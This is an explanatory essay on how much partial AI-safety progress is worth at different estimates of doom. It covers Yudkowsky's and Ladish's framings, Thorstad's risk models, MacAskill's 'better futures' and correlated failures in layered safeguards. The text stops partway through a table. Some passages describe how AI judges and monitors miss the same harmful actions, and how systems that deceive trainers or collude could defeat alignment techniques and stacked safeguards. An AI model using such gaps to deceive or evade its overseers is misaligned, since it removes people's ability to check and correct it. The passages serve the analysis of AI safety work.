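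His account of his career fits the long-run rule better than the short-run one. He says he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because the curve was steeper there. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. If one bit were worth the same at every chance of survival, he would have had no reason to treat the earlier period as more important.

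Readers also asked how the advice differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. One answer was that Yudkowsky had kept the rule and added the beliefs that the default chance of survival is very low, that most plans that seem to offer a modest chance are wishful thinking, and that the useful work is on smaller steps that would help a real plan if one turned up. This seems the best reading of the post. People who expect doom should try to raise the probability of survival, and bits are a convenient unit for comparing estimates of how much a piece of work helps.

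### Playing to your outs

The post motivated some readers and discouraged others. One reader said it had convinced them to try to solve alignment. A computer science student at MIT, who was choosing a career alongside two friends, said it had persuaded two of the three not to work on AI. Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a winter gathering later that year, expresses both reactions. The speaker hates the framing but admits that the phrase has "a way of clearing the mind."

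Within days, Jeffrey Ladish, who went on to lead Palisade Research, offered a different slogan in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. When a player of the card game Magic: The Gathering is far behind, cutting losses almost always ends in defeat. Good players instead work out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and play as if they will draw one. Ladish recommends this attitude to people who expect doom. He thinks the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's, but he objects to the mood of "dying with dignity", which makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

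Ladish agrees that people should not bet on comfortable improbabilities, but he distinguishes these from things that must go right for anyone to survive. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each 20% likely. The overall chance is 0.8%. Someone who raises one of the three to 40% doubles the overall chance to 1.6%, without having to pretend that the other two will succeed. Ladish considers this kind of work legitimate even when the rest of the plan looks unlikely to succeed.

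The main worry in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was that the slogan invites reckless bets. Nobody knows all the ways humanity could survive (its "outs"), whereas Magic players know what is in their deck. A person who can think of only one out will find drastic measures reasonable, and may ruin other outs they never noticed. A hundred people who each play to a different out may also get in each other's way. One commenter added that any win beats any loss in a game, but in life an out can improve the odds too little to justify the harm of pursuing it. A drastic act might be worth a lot of suffering if it lowers the risk by two percentage points, but might not be if it lowers it by only 0.02 points.

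Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are bad plans, and that he worries more about people who make no plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had hurt their motivation. When a critic pointed out that a few people can do great damage, Ladish called the concern legitimate but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example, Aum Shinrikyo, is not very reassuring, because the cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Ladish said he was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for him personally, but much less sure that his own framing would suit people in general.

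### Karnofsky's case that luck could be enough

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, rejected them in his 2023 essay "Success without dignity." He put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. If he is right, humanity is on a steeper part of the logistic curve, which is about nine times as steep at 10% survival as at 1%.

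Karnofsky's evidence is mostly a story about how things could go well. He thinks it plausible that aligning the first roughly human-level systems will be easy. Training on large amounts of text may give them a humanlike grasp of what their supervisors intend, and a little further training may make them act on it. Companies could add imperfect checks, such as AI systems trained to report danger in other AI systems. Safe systems might then outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the remaining safety research. He also argues that takeover is a fairly specific event, so the burden of proof is on people who consider it nearly certain. And he points out that humanity's successes often look terrible up close. People eradicated smallpox and have avoided nuclear war since 1945 through efforts that few would call orderly.

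He calls danger "likely by default," concedes that many people will find his story vague and wishful, and considers a 10% chance of survival nowhere near good enough. The three main objections he lists are that AI systems might pass human level too quickly, that they might develop ambitious goals of their own as they become capable, and that a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right and a 22% chance that none was. This is consistent with his claim that survival is more than 10% likely, but it would not support much more optimism.

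Part of the story is also out of date. In 2023 he was reassured that the leading models had undergone very little reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards results and so can reward successful deception. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and AI companies have used far more reinforcement learning since late 2024.

In a companion essay, Karnofsky says he thinks in terms of a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if they succeed a little, even when people neglect the others. He contrasts this with a plan, which is for people who will certainly fail unless several unlikely things go right.

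| Measure | What a small success could do | What a large success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Leave AI systems in training few chances to gain by deceiving people | Produce a cheap method that works far beyond human level |
| Standards and monitoring | Make companies more careful, even if the rules are voluntary and easy to game | Lead governments to adopt strict rules and enforce them abroad |
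| A careful AI company near the frontier | Fund safety work and set practices that rivals copy | Gain a lead of several months and spend it on automated safety research |
| Information security | Make it hard for a state to steal a finished model | Perhaps contain a misaligned system |

The third row is the most controversial. Karnofsky calls it the trickiest measure, with the most potential for harm. He disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which he joined in 2025.

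Karnofsky's disagreement with Yudkowsky affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will try to buy time and recruit brilliant theorists. If many small things help, then so do good relations with regulators, a decent public reputation and competent security staff. Karnofsky suspects that some people prefer the first view because it lets them avoid this less pleasant work. He may be right, but their motives don't affect whether the view is correct.

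### From dignity to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares now focus on one way to avert doom, which is getting governments to agree to halt AI development. In a December 2020 MIRI update, Soares conceded that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed." MIRI (2024) announced in its April newsletter that public communication and policy had become its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments would agree to a halt. Yudkowsky had been dismissive of that option in his 2022 post, writing that if the most careful companies backed off, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

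The two men's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a halt. Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death." The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn as they call for global AI shutdown* takes this to mean that he considers interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) and safety testing meaningless. That goes further than the quotation, which is about how he would judge the book. In 2022 he gave interpretability work as an example of something that adds dignity even if it comes too late. He could still value such work because convincing evidence of danger might persuade governments to sign a treaty.

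Some researchers have become more optimistic than Karnofsky was in 2023. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job the month before because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A low estimate like Dalrymple's doesn't show that further alignment work is pointless, because it might still remove some of the remaining 5 to 8 percentage points.

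## Does a high risk make survival less valuable?

Equal reductions in risk are equally valuable only if V, the value of the future after survival, does not depend on the level of risk. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that V often does depend on it. If the risk is high this century and stays high, humanity will probably die out fairly soon anyway, so surviving this century is worth less than people assume. Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

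The published version, *High risk, low reward*, argues against the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best ways to reduce existential risk are astronomically valuable and therefore far more important than, say, fighting poverty. Many people who believe this also believe that the risk is very high, which Thorstad takes to mean about 20% per century. He accepts their use of expected value and their ethical view that future people count as much as present ones, because he wants an argument that could persuade them.

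### A danger that returns every century

Thorstad takes his basic model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v. Each century also carries the same probability r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

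With r at 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure lowers the risk in this century and no other. If humanity survives the century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, so survival is worth

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

If the measure cuts the risk by a fraction f, it raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying this by v/r gives fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v. Harris explains in a *Summary* of the paper that humanity gains only a short future when the risk is high, while halving a low risk changes the probability very little.

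If the measure removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it is worth less on a pessimist's estimate. Removing one point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v when r is 20% and v when r is 1%.

These values are modest only by astronomical standards. Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, counts one year of the present world as 8 billion people living at 0.85 of full health. A century is then worth 680 billion healthy years of life. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 34 billion healthy years, and one microdoom at the same risk is worth 3.4 million. Thorstad's own example of a disappointing measure cuts the risk by a trillionth, which is worth about eight months of healthy life for one person. He grants that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable at present, so his argument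 doesn't support calling partial progress worthless.

### Better centuries and permanent protection

The basic model is unrealistic in several ways, and Thorstad checks whether the pessimist's argument works once they are fixed. For example, later centuries could be worth more than this one because more people may live in them and have better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under different assumptions about growth.

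| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear (v, 2v, 3v, ...) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic (v, 4v, 9v, ...) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic (v, 8v, 27v, ...) | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes risk reduction more valuable in every column, but it helps optimists much more because it puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if it faces a 20% risk per century. Still, the last row is less damaging to pessimists than Thorstad suggests. Few other projects could match a two-point cut in risk that is worth 60 centuries of present human life, even if its value is not astronomical.

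Cubic growth would suit a civilization that settles space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that humanity will expand so aggressively, especially since demographers expect the population to shrink. He is more dismissive of exponential growth, which would make the value of the future infinite if r were 20% and each century were worth at least 25% more than the last. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. Muñoz Morán handles this by letting value grow almost exponentially up to a cap, since humans can only reach a limited amount of matter.

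Thorstad also considers measures with lasting effects. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r

With r at 20%, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth just over half a century. Permanently cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries, because it raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a present-day institution, which would have to keep working for as long as humanity existed.

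### The time of perils

One assumption does reverse Thorstad's result. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which people often credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, and let V(safe) be the value of the future once the danger has passed. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

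fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe)

The first term can never exceed v, but the second can be huge. It is the fall in this century's risk (f × r) times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries times the value of the safe future. The next table again assumes a cut of a tenth, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
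|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but Thorstad's formula and table give 16.

Surviving a period of danger is extremely valuable only if the period is short and nearly complete safety follows. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend to someone with the same daily chance for a whole year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

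If the danger lasts only one century, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (v + V(safe)) at every level of risk. The usual expected-value argument for AI safety therefore assumes, often implicitly, that humanity faces one great danger and is fairly safe afterwards. With two or more dangerous centuries, a one-point reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity has to survive the same risk again.

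### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. Pessimists say the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. If anything, their reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad examines three arguments that it will fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller, as the argument requires. If all nations acted as one, for instance, they would consider everyone's safety rather than only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make the problem at most 20 times as important to them.

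Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, quickly enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks people should not develop one. Finally, the model assumes that a society spends its money optimally, but countries tend to underspend on safety that also benefits other countries.

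The third argument is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets. Settling them would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that AI itself could end the danger. Many people with a high p(doom) rely on this argument. They expect a single transition to AI systems more capable than humans. A bad transition would leave no future to protect, while a good one would give humanity powerful aligned systems that can block misaligned ones and help deal with pandemics, war and other dangers. On this view, the 20% or 80% is the risk of that one event and should not be applied again to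 every later century.

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, another report for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that a strong version of this view might need. Some concern the present danger, such as the premise that some misaligned systems will be deployed and seek power. Others require that aligned AI can later solve the remaining existential risks and keep them solved, and that the future will be good overall, including for animals. Bernard thinks it is reasonable to assign a low probability to all the premises being true together, and he warns that people who rely on this view alone may have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%.

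That seems too pessimistic here. Bernard calls the premises placeholders and says some may be unnecessary. Several of them only establish that the risk is high now, which anyone with a high p(doom) already believes. Even a 1% chance of lasting safety would make survival much more valuable. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, the risk has a 1% chance of falling permanently to 0.01% per century and a 99% chance of staying at 20%. Raising the chance of survival this century by one percentage point is then worth about 1.05v, or 21 times as much as when the risk is certain to stay at 20%. If the chance of lasting safety is 10%, the same increase is worth about 10v. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires near certainty that the risk will stay high.

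*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also discusses the extinction risk of 0.1% a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at Stern's rate and about 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018% a year. This is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because the lower rate accounts for most of the future's expected length.

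The other Rethink Priorities work, *How bad would human extinction be?*, goes beyond constant danger and a single crisis to cover 20 combinations of how risk and value might change over time. It includes what the group calls the Great Filters hypothesis, in which humanity faces several periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the case with just one such period. Later filters reduce the value of surviving the first, but not necessarily by much. If two more followed the arrival of advanced AI, each with a 50% chance of extinction, V would be a quarter of what it would be without them.

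The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, so a scenario with a tiny probability cannot outweigh the rest by offering an infinite payoff. But the value is vast in only some of them, and it depends heavily on how long a measure lasts. Muñoz Morán considers a risk of 0.2229% a year, which adds up to 20% over a century. Halving it for five years raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to only 80.4%, whereas halving it for the full century raises it to 89.4%. He contrasts a shield in space that stops asteroids for thousands of years with a law that restricts AI computing power until the next government repeals it. The law looks much more valuable if most of the danger falls while it is in force, as it might if advanced AI is about to arrive.

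How much Thorstad's argument should worry someone with a high p(doom) therefore depends on why their estimate is high. If they think alignment is an unusually hard problem that humanity only has to solve once, they can mostly ignore the argument. But if they think companies and governments handle every dangerous technology recklessly, they should expect more crises after this one and value surviving it somewhat less.

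### Improving the future instead

Suppose the danger does come only once. The expected value of the future is then S × V, where S is the chance of survival and V is the value of the future if humanity survives. If S is 10%, making the future 10% better adds 0.10 × 0.1V = 0.01V, the same as raising S by one percentage point. If S is 80%, the same improvement adds as much as raising S by eight points. Improving the future is therefore worth more to optimists, who think that future is more likely to happen.

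The philosopher William MacAskill argued for more work on V in the essay series "Better Futures". In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he contrasts making good futures better with the usual focus on preventing extinction or misaligned AI takeover, which would leave the future with roughly zero value. In *The basic case for better futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell call the two factors Surviving and Flourishing and conclude that they deserve comparable priority.

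*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reproduces his main example, in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk.

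His conclusion changes a great deal with p(doom), even if surviving futures are still worth 10% of the best.

| p(doom) | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from making surviving futures as good as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 72% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.9% |

If a surviving future is typically worth 10% of the best one, ensuring survival and making surviving futures as good as possible would bring equal gains at a p(doom) of 90%. Ensuring survival would bring the larger gain only above 90%. But the 10% is an assumption. If a surviving future were typically worth half of the best, then at a p(doom) of 20% the gain from improving surviving futures would be only four times the gain from ensuring survival.

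The size of a problem doesn't show how much of it people can solve, so the assumptions about effort from the earlier sections matter here. On the S-curve, when S is 10%, doubling the odds of survival is worth as much as making the future 82% better. When S is 80%, it is worth only as much as making the future 11% better. Ben expects a doubling of effort to add six points at any starting level, which is worth as much as making the future 60% better when S is 10% and 7.5% better when S is 80%. In both cases, the argument for working on survival gets stronger as p(doom) rises. Ana expects nothing from extra effort on survival, so she should prefer almost any improvement to the future, even though she gives that future only a 20% chance of happening.

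MacAskill argues that work on flourishing is much more neglected than work on survival, but he calls doubts about its tractability the strongest argument against his view. In *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) argues that long-term trajectories are too complex, the evidence too thin and robust interventions too hard to identify for such work to compete with reducing existential risk. This is a serious problem for MacAskill. Raising p(doom) from 20% to 90% cuts the chance of survival, and so the expected value of a given improvement to the future, by a factor of eight. People could easily disagree by more than that about how likely it is that anyone today can improve the distant future at all.

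Thorstad's argument applies both to protecting the future and to improving it. If the risk returns every century, the future is shorter in expectation, so there is less to gain from either. He suggests that people who think the risk is persistently high may do better to help those alive now.

Manheim was writing for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good. As *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* explains, from March 17 to 23, 2025, users marked on a scale whether additional work should go to preventing extinction or to increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill took part in a live symposium. The forum returned to the subject in April 2026 with a week on his essays and reposted the *Supplement* on Surviving and Flourishing for it.

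One user, jackva, objected that settling the question would achieve little because few interventions clearly belong on one side. Preventing AI takeover, for example, could fall on either side. MacAskill counts a takeover by misaligned AI as a failure to survive, but Greenblatt expects only a quarter of takeovers to end in human extinction. If "extinction" in the forum's debate means that all humans die, most of the benefit of preventing a takeover would count as improving a future in which humanity survives.

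## Do partial safety measures add up?

The value of a safety measure depends on what other measures exist and how they combine with it. Several safeguards may back each other up, so that a catastrophe happens only if all fail. Humanity may face several threats, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Or a plan for survival may have several requirements and fail if any one is not met. The same improvement can be worth a lot in one situation and almost nothing in another.

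### Safeguards in layers

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, and each misses 20% of dangerous failures. If they miss failures independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Engineers call stacking safeguards defense in depth, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to it. How well it works depends on correlated failure, which is how often several safeguards fail together for the same reason. If three safeguards each miss 20% of failures and they all miss the same ones, 20% still get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

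Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same inputs. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two safeguards that each miss 20%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | What the second safeguard removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 points |
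| 0.25 | 8% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

A second layer is therefore still useful when the layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, but only half as useful as it would be if they failed independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open model and found that the safeguards tended to be vulnerable to the same harmful requests, partly because some requests were easier to get past any of them.

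A shared cause of failure also limits what extra layers can achieve. Suppose that a shared cause, such as an AI system having learned to deceive its overseers, defeats all three safeguards in 10% of cases, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each still misses 20% overall, about 10.1% of failures get past all three. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower this by only a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of them could bring it below 10%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would lower it to about 5.1%.

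Researchers have started to measure how often real safeguards miss the same things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that a safeguard should block, two of the judges each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%. That is nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

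Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical (geometric mean) miss rate of one layer. The two judges come to

ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3 layers

while the rules and a judge come to about 2.1. Improving a safeguard on its own doesn't necessarily help the stack, either. An extra pack of rules cut the rule list's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (this time counting referrals to a human as misses), but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

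These results don't show that adding a rule list makes an AI system safe. The rules missed 53% of the actions in an unfamiliar domain. Yang found no sign of correlation between rules and judges but could not establish that they were independent. Nobody adapted attacks to the safeguards, as a capable misaligned system might.

Other studies suggest that combining AI judges achieves less than their number implies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models, mostly on whether one statement follows from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

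k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. At the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Using models from different companies to check each other may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The 2025 study also found that errors overlap more among accurate models. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests. Yang's results favor combining different kinds of mechanism over different suppliers.

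### Which alignment techniques fail together?

Techniques meant to align a superhuman system are much harder to test than safeguards on agents, so Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques by argument. They begin with an example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. They then ask which of seven conditions could defeat each of the seven techniques.

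Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, a variant uses an AI system's preferences instead, and weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that these three share nearly all their weaknesses. Two other techniques look more complementary. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

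| Condition | Feedback-based training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The system deceives its trainers from early in training | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude with each other | Vulnerable, unless all feedback is human | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
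| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misconduct | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good conduct in training generalizes badly to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

The seventh condition is that developers won't accept the sacrifices that safety requires. It mainly threatens the two remaining techniques, which avoid most of the other conditions. One of these techniques, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

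On this analysis, another version of feedback training adds little protection, while a working form of debate might add a lot. But debate has not been shown to work in a state-of-the-art system, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques could share every weakness in the table and still often fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which may differ more from the seven techniques than the techniques do from each other.

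### Several separate threats

Suppose humanity faces five independent threats, each with a 37% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It survives only if it escapes all five, so its chance of survival is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Removing any one threat multiplies that chance by 1/0.63, or about 1.6.

| Threats remaining | p(doom) | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5.8 points |
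| 4 | 84% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 75% | 14.7 points |
| 2 | 60% | 23.3 points |
| 1 | 37% | 37 points |

Partial progress is worth more here when other threats have already been removed. The first group to remove a threat gains under six points, and the last gains 37, even if their work is equally good. A group choosing now should therefore consider how likely the other threats are to disappear. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of disappearing, removing the fifth is worth about 16 points on average.

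Improving one of several layered safeguards is worth less when the others are good, unlike removing one of several threats, which is worth more when the others are under control. For example, cutting a safeguard's miss rate from 20% to 10% stops an extra 10% of failures if it is the only safeguard, 2% if it has one independent backup that misses 20%, and 0.4% if it has two such backups.

Correlated failures make a stack of safeguards less effective, but correlation between a given set of threats lowers their total risk, because the catastrophes would tend to happen together. If the same recklessness caused all five threats, so that either all of them struck or none did, p(doom) would be 37%. Removing four of the threats would leave it at 37%, while eliminating the recklessness would reduce it to zero.

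People tend to get this kind of problem wrong. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 participants to make choices of this kind, such as dividing a fixed budget among several independent risks. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because

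9% × 40% = 3.6%, but 4% × 80% = 3.2%

When Elga posted the study on a forum, a commenter replied that he thought the real chance of surviving each risk was close to 100%. If every risk is below 10%, the gains from reducing them nearly add up, so a planner can compare them one at a time. Elga largely agreed. If the chances of survival are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. According to Elga, Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* that the effect matters little when all the risks are very small.

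If the total risk this century is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, removing one risk would leave humanity with at least a 5 in 6 chance of escaping the rest. Removing a 3% risk would therefore raise humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 2.5 percentage points. The remaining risks matter more when p(doom) is 90%. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending humanity's future should expect removing an independent 10% risk from pandemics to add one percentage point, while someone who puts the AI risk at 10% should expect it to add nine.

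In the main text, Ord recommends dividing resources among risks in proportion to their contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he hardly tries to estimate tractability, though he admits it is a key consideration. The objection matters more at high levels of risk. Cutting a risk by a given number of percentage points is worth most for the largest risk, but that risk may also be the hardest to reduce.

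### Requirements that must all be met

Surviving five threats amounts to meeting five requirements, so the same arithmetic applies to a plan with several essential steps. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Making a product takes n tasks, and expected output is proportional to

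q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q measures how well a worker does one task. Raising one q adds an amount proportional to the product of all the others. Skilled workers are therefore most valuable alongside other skilled workers, and one careless worker can waste everyone else's effort. If ten workers each have a 99% chance of doing their task properly, the product has a 90% chance of working. If each has an 80% chance, it has an 11% chance.

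Suppose, as an invented example, that survival requires that an alignment technique that works on superhuman systems exists (50% likely), that researchers find it in time (40% likely if it exists), and that every leading company uses it (2% likely if researchers find it). The chance of survival is then 0.4%. Guaranteeing that a technique exists would raise the chance of survival to only 0.8%. Increasing the chance of adoption to 12% would raise it to 2.4%.

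This is a serious argument against partial progress, but it depends on adoption staying unlikely. A researcher who thinks companies will ignore any costly safety technique has reason to consider better techniques nearly worthless. If the chance of adoption were 80%, though, guaranteeing a technique would be worth 16 points instead of 0.4. Even a one in ten chance of such an improvement makes the research worth about 2 points on average. The research may take years, so researchers have to start before they know whether adoption will become more likely.

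Because the probabilities multiply, it also helps to work on several requirements together. If two requirements each have a 10% chance of being met, doubling either chance raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and doubling both raises it to 4%. Two groups that judge their projects separately might each consider a one-point gain too small and so miss a combined gain of three points.

### Four routes to survival

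Most people don't think survival depends on a single plan. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but they don't count the mere loss of political control. They describe four routes and a main difficulty for each:

- Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Heavy investment and rapid progress make this doubtful, and large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous even without superintelligence.
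- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI so powerful. Every important country would have to agree, despite strong incentives to continue.
- Alignment: powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. Indifference might be enough, but competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could still produce conflict.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Small chances of failure would accumulate over a very long period.

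Cappelen and colleagues treat the routes as layers, so doom requires all of them to fail:

p(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier routes having failed, so the formula can allow for correlation if people adjust their estimates accordingly. For example, if alignment has failed, the estimate for oversight should reflect how well it would work against misaligned systems, which may be much less well than it works today.

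The table uses their example estimates and adds the benefit of making oversight ten percentage points more likely to succeed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) | Fall in p(doom) if oversight gains 10 points |
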